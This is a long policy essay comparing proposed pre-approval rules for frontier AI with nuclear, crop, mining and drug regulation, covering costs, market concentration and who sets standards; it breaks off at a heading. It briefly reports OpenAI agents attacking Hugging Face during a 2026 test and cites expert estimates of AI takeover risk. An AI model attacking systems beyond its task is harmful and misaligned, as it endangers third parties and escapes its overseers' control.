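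Regulators helped make reactors unaffordable. Time reports that safety and environmental concerns stretched the average construction time from about seven years in 1970 to twelve about a decade later. If a utility has borrowed $1 billion at 10% interest, five more years add about $610 million to what it owes. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* recounts that in 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors until 1975, put changes in regulatory procedures and licensing delays at the top of its list of reasons for rising costs. The list also included late equipment, a shortage of skilled workers and inflation.

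*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the best attempt to trace the costs. It found that 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the materials, equipment and labor that went into the plant itself. A 1988 government cost database lists many reasons for this, including rapid growth in safety rules, work that had to be redone when requirements changed, and inspections that preoccupied managers. Neither the database nor the paper gives an estimate of how much of the increase was due to regulation. But the paper did find that containment buildings more than doubled in cost by 2017 partly because of safety rules and partly because workers got much less done per hour than the industry had expected.

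A second round of approvals also suggests that permission wasn't the main obstacle. From 2012 to 2018, the NRC issued licenses to build and operate 14 reactors. Companies have finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and those cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Two is the number of reactors that companies finished from this round, but Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) repeats a mistaken claim that regulators had approved only two nuclear plants since 1989.

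Congress and the president have since pushed for faster decisions. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut fees for companies developing new types of reactor and told the NRC to make efficient licensing part of its mission. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and ordered a complete revision of the NRC's rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes one result, a 553-page proposal published in July 2026.

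The NRC has also started issuing construction permits again. In March 2026 it approved construction of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming, the first commercial reactor it had approved in nearly a decade. According to POWER Magazine's *A Historic First*, the technical review took less than 18 months, nine months less than the agency had estimated. The Tennessee Valley Authority got a permit for a small reactor after a 14-month review (NRC, 2026). In November the agency issued a permit for a four-reactor plant in Texas, which it counted as its third for an advanced reactor that year (NRC, 2026).

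These permits have not yet added any nuclear power. The companies still need operating licenses, and the chemical company Dow has not decided whether to build the Texas plant, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Still, officials applying the same phrase issued 23 construction permits in 1974, none in 1994 and at least three in 2026.

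Another reform addresses a problem AI developers share, which is that some evidence exists only after the machine is built. Under a rule the NRC finalized in October 2026, a company can support its application with data from a demonstration reactor authorized by the Department of Energy or the military. As ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* notes, the company must still identify where its commercial plant differs from the demonstration. An AI regulator could accept evidence from closely supervised internal use on the same condition.

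### Europe's pause on genetically modified crops

Europe's record is much closer to a de facto ban, because companies kept applying. Under the 1990 directive, a company applied to one national government, which had 90 days to assess the product. The other governments then had 60 days to object. If any did, the European Commission drafted a decision and national representatives voted on it.

Officials approved 18 products this way by October 1998, and then approvals stopped. Voters had become suspicious of food regulators after the mad cow disease crisis. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing modified products. Together they had enough votes to deny any proposal the majority it needed. The EU's scientific committees had given favorable opinions on several of the products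 awaiting approval.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. The EU argued that there was no moratorium, since no law or formal decision had imposed one. In 2006 a WTO panel rejected this defense. It found that the EU had maintained a general de facto moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, and had unduly delayed the approval of 24 of the 27 products at issue.

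The panel left governments free to refuse a product they were unsure about, or to approve it for a limited time or with conditions, but they had to finish the approval procedure. It didn't rule on whether the crops were safe, or deny that governments could require approval. Critics of AI rules could apply the same test by asking whether officials ever reach a decision.

The EU resumed approvals in May 2004 with a sweet corn for eating, and it has since authorized dozens of modified crops for food and animal feed. But it has hardly ever let farmers grow them. As of 2025, the only one grown there was a maize that officials had approved in 1998. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell another maize for planting. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application, but as of 2025 the Commission still hadn't approved it.

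### Two laws that required a demonstration

In California and Wisconsin, the wording of the laws mattered more than the officials who applied them. In 1976, California's legislature passed a law that allowed no new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste. The law exempted plants already under way. In January 1978, the commission found that no such method existed. San Diego Gas & Electric, which wanted to build two reactors at Sundesert, couldn't get an exemption from the legislature and cancelled them that year.

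The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, and nobody has met the condition. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a permanent site for the waste in 1987, but the federal government stopped work on it around 2010. The law was still in force in 2025, when a bill to exempt small reactors failed to pass.

A utility could not get permission for a reactor in California, however safe its design, because only the federal government could supply what the law required. The economic threshold Wasil and colleagues suggested for AI has a similar problem, as does the Statement on Superintelligence's demand for public support.

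Wisconsin's "prove it first" law concerned mines in sulfide ore, which can release acid and heavy metals into water for decades. To get a permit, a company had to identify a mine in similar rock in the United States or Canada that had operated for at least 10 years without polluting water, and one that had been closed for at least 10 years without polluting water. Lawmakers passed the law with large majorities in 1998, while a company was trying to open a zinc and copper mine near Crandon. The company offered three mines, in Arizona, California and northern Canada, as proof. Two Native American tribes bought the site in 2003 and ended the project before the state made a final decision on that evidence.

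No company got a permit under the law, but only one seriously tried, so we can't tell whether the condition was impossible or just very hard to meet. Governor Scott Walker signed a repeal in December 2017, but by 2025 no company had permission to open a new sulfide mine in Wisconsin. This suggests the law wasn't the only obstacle.

Wisconsin's condition also discouraged better technology. A company with a cleaner way to mine couldn't have relied on its own tests, because someone elsewhere would have had to use the method, close the mine and wait ten years. A similar rule for AI would be far worse, because a developer would have replaced its model several times before the model had the required record.

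### Drug approval as a counterexample

American drug approval is the best evidence that officials can demand strict proof and still approve many products. From 2015 to 2024, the FDA's main drug center approved between 22 and 59 new drugs each year. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, but most of the failures happen before a company applies for final approval. The FDA eventually approves around nine in ten of the applications it receives.

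A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA a plan for human trials. If the agency doesn't object within 30 days, the trials can begin. Phase 1 usually tests for basic safety in 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tries the drug on up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 often involves thousands. The FDA then aims to decide whether to approve the drug within 10 months of accepting a standard application for review, or within 6 months if the drug could be a major improvement. If the FDA misses that deadline, the company must keep waiting.

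In 1992, under pressure from AIDS patients, the FDA began to grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that a drug probably works, such as a shrinking tumor. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients benefit. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) reports that in some areas of medicine, officials now approve most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints.

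These rules are weakest after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, the makers had completed 26 and submitted 8 more for review. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found in 2019 that it didn't work, but the agency took until 2023 to remove it from the market. If an AI regulator let a company release a model early in return for later evidence, that evidence might arrive after people had stopped using the model or after it had caused harm.

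In the debate that Shapira hosted, Dean Ball argued that the FDA would find it hard to drop its outdated assumption that one treatment suits everyone with the same disease, because a whole industry now depends on running large, expensive trials. He saw no obvious way to change this, and concluded that anyone who wants a new system of prior approval should have to meet a high burden of proof.

The FDA has adapted more than this suggests. In 2017 it approved a treatment made from each patient's own immune cells and a cancer drug for tumors with a particular genetic feature, wherever in the body they grow. In 2025 it took about a week to authorize a gene-editing treatment designed for a single baby. But that was an emergency exception, and companies that want to sell personalized treatments widely still have a much harder time. Ball is probably right that an AI regulator would find its first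 methods hard to replace, which is a good reason for the law to specify the required outcome and not the tests.

### Where drug approval fits AI

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, wrote a well-known history of the FDA and some of the first mathematical models of approval regulation. He and Carson Ezell argue that the FDA's power comes from combining required tests with a veto. Companies run the tests carefully because they need approval, and officials can make better decisions because they see the results. Most of the cost to a company comes from the tests rather than the agency's decision.

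Requiring proof of safety worked for drugs partly because of conditions that already existed or developed alongside the agency. Officials know which molecule they are judging and which company is responsible for it. Insurers and doctors make it hard to sell an unapproved drug in secret. Researchers have studied common dangers such as liver damage for decades, so they know where to look, and harms usually occur often enough in trials to be counted.

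Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Training the most capable models is expensive, so regulators may have only a few companies to watch, and the owners of large data centers could notice an undeclared training run. Carpenter and Ezell warn that this could change if more efficient methods let many small laboratories build such models.

It is less clear what an AI regulator would be approving, since people can keep modifying a model after its release. Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem. In the debate, Ball described a company that did not consult the FDA before releasing genetically engineered bacteria for people to brush onto their teeth, because the law treated the bacteria as probiotics. Almost every AI product could raise such questions.

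Secrecy also matters more for AI models than for drugs. A drug that fails its trials poses little danger in storage, but thieves could copy and use an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some models need approval before training. Officials would also need enough staff to check that developers had done the tests. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

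Carpenter and Ezell identify two main obstacles. One is enforcement, particularly if developers can move to countries with weaker rules. The other, which they think may be the most important, is the lack of established warning signs for a catastrophe. Testers tend to look for disasters that someone has already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests of the American mortgage giants didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

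Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval regulation for AI is impossible. European drug regulators, who used to be more lenient, later moved toward American standards instead of undercutting them. US federal drug regulation began in 1906 with only the power to remove bad drugs from sale, decades before the laws of 1938 and 1962. AI regulators could likewise start with reporting duties and learn which tests are useful. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that a severe harm may come before regulators have learned enough, and that it may be hard to recover from. Their paper gives good reason to doubt that an FDA for AI would have worked in 2024, but also good reason to start building the parts it would need.

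### What keeps an approval regime open

When approvals stop, the first thing to check is whether companies are still applying. In Europe, companies had products waiting and officials wouldn't decide, while in American nuclear power most companies had left. The test is imperfect because companies also stop applying when they expect to fail. San Diego Gas & Electric made the last serious attempt in California, and the lack of later applicants doesn't make the state's law less of a ban.

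Deadlines help only if something happens when officials miss them. Europe's directive had deadlines for the early steps, but applications stalled anyway. The FDA's 30-day limit before human trials is stronger because the company may proceed if the agency does nothing. The American AI Security Act would apply the same rule to the release of AI models. This is riskier for a release than for a small trial, since an understaffed agency that fell behind could let a dangerous model reach millions of people. A legislature could instead let developers go to court to demand a decision. Pioneer won such a case but still didn't get its approval, so the court would need the power to set and enforce a deadline.

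A company can also run the FDA's tests itself, on its own product, and officials say in advance what the tests will measure. In California, the proof had to come from the federal government, and in Wisconsin it had to come from mines that other companies had usually dug long before. An AI law would be less likely to have this problem if every condition concerned something the developer could change, such as the model, its safeguards or who may use it.

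Staged approval works best when the cheap tests come first. A drug company can learn from a phase 1 trial that a drug is toxic before it pays for a much larger trial. Nuclear companies used to get a construction permit early and spend billions before they knew whether they could run the plant. The owners of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished it for over $5 billion and got a full-power license in 1989, but it never operated commercially because state and local officials thought the area could not be evacuated safely. AI developers face a similar risk if they pay for training before they learn what release requires. Agreeing on the tests during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, would reduce that risk.

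Political support may matter most to whether regulators approve a product, and a statute can't guarantee it. European ministers blocked crops that their own scientific advisers had cleared, because voters distrusted the crops. Officials who fear voters might never approve a safe reactor or AI model either. American officials sped up nuclear reviews when Congress and two presidents wanted more reactors. Political pressure can also weaken a regulator. In June 2025, weeks after ordering the NRC to work faster, Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he was fired without cause. Officials who fear for their jobs might approve a reactor or AI model that is unsafe.

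A legislature can make it harder for officials to impose a ban without admitting it. It can require them to publish every decision and the reasons for it, along with the number of pending applications and how long each has been pending. Officials could still refuse every model, but developers would have a decision to challenge and voters would know there was a ban.

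## Whether such rules would entrench the largest developers

A safety-proof requirement could leave the public with only a handful of companies to buy from, even if officials kept approving models. Critics who expect this describe several ways it could happen. Proving safety might cost every developer about the same amount, which would hurt small firms most. Large firms might shape the rules to suit themselves. Or a government might ban the most powerful systems for everyone except a few approved researchers. A law could easily have one of these problems without the others.

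### What a $20 million safety case would cost

Suppose a safety case costs $20 million for any developer. (The figure is invented, since safety cases for frontier models are too new to have a standard price.) A developer with annualized revenue of $65 billion would spend about 0.03% of it on the case, while a firm with annual revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. If the smaller firm released five models in a year and needed a new case for each, it would spend its entire revenue on safety cases.

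A size threshold changes this a lot. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes duties only for developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. In the table, every firm is assumed to train models that large, and the two smallest are assumed to spend less than $1 billion on research.

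| AI revenue per year | Share spent with no threshold | Share spent with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $2 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| $490 million | 4.1% | Nothing |
| $100 million | 20% | Nothing |

With the threshold, the heaviest burden falls on firms just above it, which may be the most likely to challenge the largest developers. A firm with $490 million in revenue and a 20% profit margin would need another $100 million in sales to pay for its first safety case, so it might prefer to stay below the threshold. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic found a similar pattern across the American economy. They estimated that the share of wages spent on complying with regulations peaked at workplaces with about 500 employees.

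The cost of a safety case would probably rise with the model's capabilities, though. The developer of a weak model could argue briefly that it can't do serious harm, while the developer of a very capable one would need much more evidence. Training a frontier model already costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and a $20 million safety case would add only 2% to a $1 billion project. For now, the cost of training is a much bigger barrier to small firms at the frontier than a safety case would be.

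That could change if training gets much cheaper. If a model at the *Certified Safe* threshold costs about $1 million to train by 2028, as projected, the safety case would cost 20 times as much as the training.

Delay can also hurt small firms more than paperwork costs do. If a startup with no other product spends $5 million a month, a six-month review costs it $30 million. A large developer can keep selling its older models while it waits.

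### Evidence from privacy law and medicine

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and covers companies of nearly every size. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 websites used before and after that date. A week after it, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but the law's effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had watched most closely.

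Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect on apps. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of them to disappear and halved the number of new apps. But many app developers are tiny, and most would fall far below any threshold in the AI proposals.

Drug approval is a closer comparison because companies have to supply proof before they sell anything. The economist L. G. Thomas concluded in 1990 that stricter FDA regulation had severely reduced research productivity at small American drug companies. He found that large companies lost much less and gained sales because they had fewer competitors. Small biotechnology companies have since become a major source of new drugs, but many of them sell or license their discoveries to a large company that can afford the final trials. Small AI developers might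 likewise keep inventing but depend on a few large companies to get their inventions approved.

### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, can't promise to control how people use them later, however much they spend on a safety case. Howard (2023) raised this objection early, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to a white paper on licensing frontier models. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI or Google. Howard wrote that an open model could "never provide the same safety guarantees" as an approved closed one, even if both had exactly the same training.

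Howard expected such rules to leave the public with a narrow service like ChatGPT while people inside the companies kept the full model. Those people could then use it to build better models and increase the companies' lead. He also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That claim is hard to defend after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

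He is right about guarantees, but an open developer can supply some evidence. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. They concluded that even this copy fell short of the capability level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards.

This kind of argument works only while a model is too weak to do serious harm. Once models are more capable than that, the developer of a closed model can rely on safeguards, but the developer of an open one can't, because users can remove them. If Anthropic had published the weights of Opus 5.5, it would have lost its main arguments about known biological weapons and cyberattacks. An affirmative safety requirement would therefore ban open models at a lower level of capability than closed ones. Small firms and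 academics who build on open models would be affected even if the law exempted them.

When Howard wrote his essay, the best open models were weaker than GPT-4. By 2026 they were far better than GPT-4, though still behind the best closed models, and most of the strongest came from Chinese companies. An American law would not stop those companies from publishing their models. American developers of closed models might then face less competition from American open models but just as much from Chinese ones, unless Congress also banned people from using the Chinese models.

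A threshold would also exempt some developers of open models. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took at most about half the computing power in Anthropic's threshold. A company that had trained nothing larger would have no duties under the framework.

### Which companies asked for rules

The largest developers have disagreed for years about mandatory rules, though all of them should want such rules if the rules simply protected them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic cautiously favored the amended bill. In 2025 Anthropic backed SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic says it has also advocated for New York's RAISE Act, an Illinois bill and the EU's code of practice.

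That year, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund of over $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. Meta started its own fund in California and refused to sign the EU code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta could afford any compliance costs, but it was also the best-known American publisher of open-weight models.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do and promised to support state laws until Congress acted. OpenAI's proposals included evaluations that a model would have to undergo before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI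 wanted the rules to apply mainly to a few large laboratories, not to startups, according to Kurs' *OpenAI called on the US to introduce mandatory safety rules*.

Critics see these requests as an attempt to shut out competitors. After Sam Altman's 2023 testimony, Law & Liberty argued that licensing would let companies lobby the government to suppress their rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, made a similar argument in November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarizes him as saying that even regulating only frontier laboratories lets the incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out.

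The largest developers do lobby. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). But their proposals do more to limit the government's power over them than to burden small rivals. OpenAI's June framework would require an evaluation by a federal agency before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the agency couldn't block a model and that the developer could release it if the agency missed its deadline.

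Anthropic's draft bill reflects the same priority, since only a federal judge could halt a model and some state laws would no longer apply. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz accused the company of protecting its business at the expense of safety. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, found it "pretty reasonable" but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act. He noted that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since officials have already used export controls to restrict Claude Fable.

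Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. In his statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said Anthropic would revise the language on state laws to leave states a larger role.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Dario Amodei asked for stronger rules, including risk assessments, mandatory testing and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He still opposed stopping or pausing AI development. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) called this self-serving, since Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The timing also made political sense, because Democrats were about to take control of Congress (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles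 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

Accepting a disadvantage alone is better evidence of a company's sincerity than asking for rules that bind everyone. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that the company had released new frontier models earlier that month.

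The two motives can also support the same rule. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that a law stops developers from quietly dropping their safety commitments as competition intensifies. If one company already spends $20 million on safety cases and its rival spends nothing, a law that requires them adds costs only for the rival. The law protects the public from the rival's shortcuts and the careful company from a competitor with lower costs. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that both gained from laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. We therefore can't judge whether a rule is good from a company's reasons for supporting it.

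### Who would gain from a halt

Dean Ball feared that a prohibition with exceptions would create a sanctioned monopoly. In the debate Shapira hosted, he said this might be a "global governmental cartel". Miotti's single international laboratory would be such a monopoly by design. It would also take the most valuable research away from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, unless governments chose them to run the laboratory.

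Critics can't fully maintain both that a rule is a ban and that it would entrench the largest developers. If no developer can supply the proof, the largest ones can't sell a new frontier model either. That would seriously hurt companies whose investors are paying for future growth.

A halt could still protect the products the largest developers already sell, depending on how the law treats existing models. If those models can stay on the market without proof, but a newcomer has to supply proof for a model that is no more capable, the incumbents would have little to fear from new competitors. American clean-air law similarly set stricter limits for new power plants than for old ones, which gave owners a reason to keep the old ones running. If the law instead requires proof only for models more capable than any on the market, smaller rivals could catch up while the halt kept the leaders from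 advancing.

A rule that covers only release could help the leading developers in another way, because they could keep using an unreleased model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. Howard feared a similar outcome, in which insiders have the full model and everyone else gets a limited service. Amodei's proposals would reduce this advantage. He wants risk assessments before training and internal use, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help to build its successor.

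### Putting the duties on large companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. They argue that a high spending threshold would spare startups, reduce the pressure toward concentration and let the government use its few experts where they matter most.

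A covered company might have to report regularly on new dangerous capabilities, protect its algorithms from theft and appoint a chief risk officer who answers to the board. The strictest rules might require constant inspections like those at nuclear plants. The company wouldn't have to work out whether each update counts as a new model, and a single $20 million program could cover five models, or $4 million per model. Regulating the company this way would also weaken the charge that the rules are a ban in disguise, since a company can show how it manages risk more easily than it can prove that a model is safe. But if the law required proof that everything the company does is acceptably safe, the company would again face the difficulty of proving safety.

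Companies could try to evade the trigger by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. The paper answers that courts already know how to deal with this in banking and labor law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such splitting would be obvious.

A more serious problem is that a small company might build a dangerous model. Suppose the leading developer spends $1 billion on training, and the computing power needed for the same capability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After three years, a follower could match that model for about $37 million and have no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. A lower trigger would cover more of them but also bring back the burden on small firms.

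Public money could ease that trade-off. Anthropic's framework suggests the government or a common industry fund should pay outside evaluators, mainly so that they don't depend on the companies they judge. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. If the public paid $15 million of the $20 million, the cost to the firm with $100 million in revenue would fall from 20% of revenue to 5%.

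To help an AI startup, however, the subsidy would have to cover the cost of the tests themselves, including the computing power and the experts to run them. The FDA can waive its application fee of over $4 million for a small company's first drug, but the company still has to pay for clinical trials that cost far more.

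## Who would write the standards and judge the evidence

Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether a developer has stayed within that limit. Critics object that unelected officials would make choices about risk that belong to voters. They also argue that most of the available experts already believe AI threatens humanity, so no developer could satisfy them. Addressing one complaint can make the other worse. If a law lets politicians decide, for example, voters gain some control, but the experts lose their independence.

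### What Congress can leave to officials

Finding out whether Tern has an accident in fewer than 1 task in 10,000 takes technical skill. Choosing 1 in 10,000 as the limit is a judgment about how much risk people should accept in return for what Tern can do, and engineers have no special authority on that.

American officials have often both written the standards and judged the evidence. Congress asked for "adequate protection" from nuclear plants and "reasonable certainty" that pesticide residues do no harm, but appointed officials chose the corresponding numerical goals and limits.

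The Constitution allows Congress to let an agency write the standards as long as Congress gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has applied that test loosely. In 2001 the Court upheld a law that told the EPA to set the air-quality limits needed to protect public health. It held that Congress didn't have to specify how much pollution was too much. The Court kept the test in 2025 by six votes to three. Justice William Rehnquist argued for a stricter rule in 1980, when he cast the fifth vote against OSHA's benzene limit. He thought Congress itself had to decide how to weigh workers' lives against costs, but no other justice joined his opinion.

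Since 2022 the Court has also required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. An agency that tried to license frontier models under an old statute would probably lose in court, but Congress could explicitly give it that power in a new one.

Judges would also interpret the statute. For forty years, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example of a subject on which Congress can hardly see a week ahead. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress can still give an agency discretion, with words like "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then check that the agency stayed within its powers and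 explained its decision.

Suppose a law requires "reasonable assurance" that a frontier model is safe, "as determined by" a commission. If Tern's developer claims that Tern isn't a frontier model, a judge decides whether it is. If the commission sets the limit at 1 in 100,000, a judge mainly asks whether the commission gave good reasons. If the commission finds that Tern's 30,000 test tasks didn't resemble real use, a judge will rarely overrule it. *Loper Bright* therefore does little to return the choice of threshold to voters. For voters to have that choice, their representatives would have to write the threshold into the law.

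### The executives who decide now

Defenders reply that without a rule, a few company executives make the same choices. Anthropic and OpenAI set their own thresholds and decide whether their models meet them, and nobody elected the people who do this. In the debate Shapira hosted, Max Tegmark said that Dario Amodei had talked about a 15% to 25% risk, and that Sam Altman had said it could be "lights out for everybody". Tegmark concluded that they were "clearly comfortable with 5% or higher". His conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an executive may think the danger will exist whether or not his company takes part, but the public still had no say in accepting that danger.

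Critics can answer that the power is at least split among several companies. The Blaze's *Bern notice*, an opinion column on the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, warns that a mistake or abuse by a single federal agency could affect the whole country at once, and prefers to leave more to the states. This is a good argument about wrong refusals, since people can still use a model in one state if another blocks it, but it fails for catastrophic releases, where the least careful company decides for everyone. If five companies each have an independent 1% chance of releasing a catastrophic model by mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%.

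### The charge that the experts share a creed

Some critics make the second complaint in strong language. A commenter on one of Dean Ball's essays called the claims of people worried about extinction "a telltale sign of religious ideology". More careful critics point to money and careers, and much of what they describe is on the public record.

Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress. It also reported that the RAND Corporation, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute hired Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. The year before, he had put the chance of AI taking over at 22%.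 METR, which tested Opus 5.5, began as a project inside a nonprofit that Christiano founded. Yoshua Bengio signed the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. He has also chaired the government-commissioned International AI Safety Report and the group that drafted the section on technical risk mitigation in the EU's code of practice.

Critics conclude that one small network pays for the research, staffs the institutes and writes the standards. A network does exist, but that doesn't mean its members would reject a safe model, and METR's work is some evidence that they wouldn't. In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. People determined to prove that AI was about to run out of control would have had little reason to publish that result.

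Specialists in most fields also worry more than other people about the danger they study, partly because worried people choose to study it. The network doesn't control everything. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that over half the members of the main European committee writing standards for the AI Act came from companies or consultancies.

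In Washington, politicians have pushed the experts the other way. The Trump administration has renamed the US institute twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This April the administration pushed out the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Fall was a neuroscientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*

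By November the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some critics fear the center will soften its findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. Either way, a developer dealing with the center in late 2026 would have had more reason to worry about the president's view of the company than about the staff's beliefs on extinction.

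### How far the estimates differ

The charge would matter less if all experts gave similar estimates of the risk, but they don't. The table shows median answers from three surveys, two of which included "superforecasters" or safety specialists. (Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events.)

| Who answered | Number | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 89 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
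| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Some of 80 experts on various risks | The same | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 1,300 | AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | 5% |
| Safety researchers, 2021 | 44 | The future is drastically worse because AI doesn't do what its operators intended | 30% |

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed the AI researchers, and Rob Bensinger surveyed the safety researchers. The last row is the hardest to compare, because a drastically worse future need not involve extinction. Only 44 of the 117 people Bensinger contacted responded, and only about 15% of those Grace and colleagues contacted. Wording also matters a lot. When Grace and colleagues asked another group of about 660 researchers specifically about humans' inability to control AI, the median doubled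 to 10%.

The tournament gives the cleanest comparison, since both groups answered the same question after months of debate. The AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'. In 2023 the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics discuss the subject for weeks. Neither group changed its forecasts much, and at the end the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, while the skeptics' was 0.12%.

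Nobody can say whether the superforecasters or the AI experts are right about extinction, but their forecasts of AI progress offer a hint about which group better understands the technology. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Both groups were badly wrong, the experts somewhat less so, but a better forecast about mathematics doesn't make them right about catastrophe.

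In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found that the least worried were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. The survey doesn't show whether people start to worry once they understand the arguments, as a defender would say, or whether people who already worry are the ones who learn the vocabulary, as a critic would say.

### Ball's two panels

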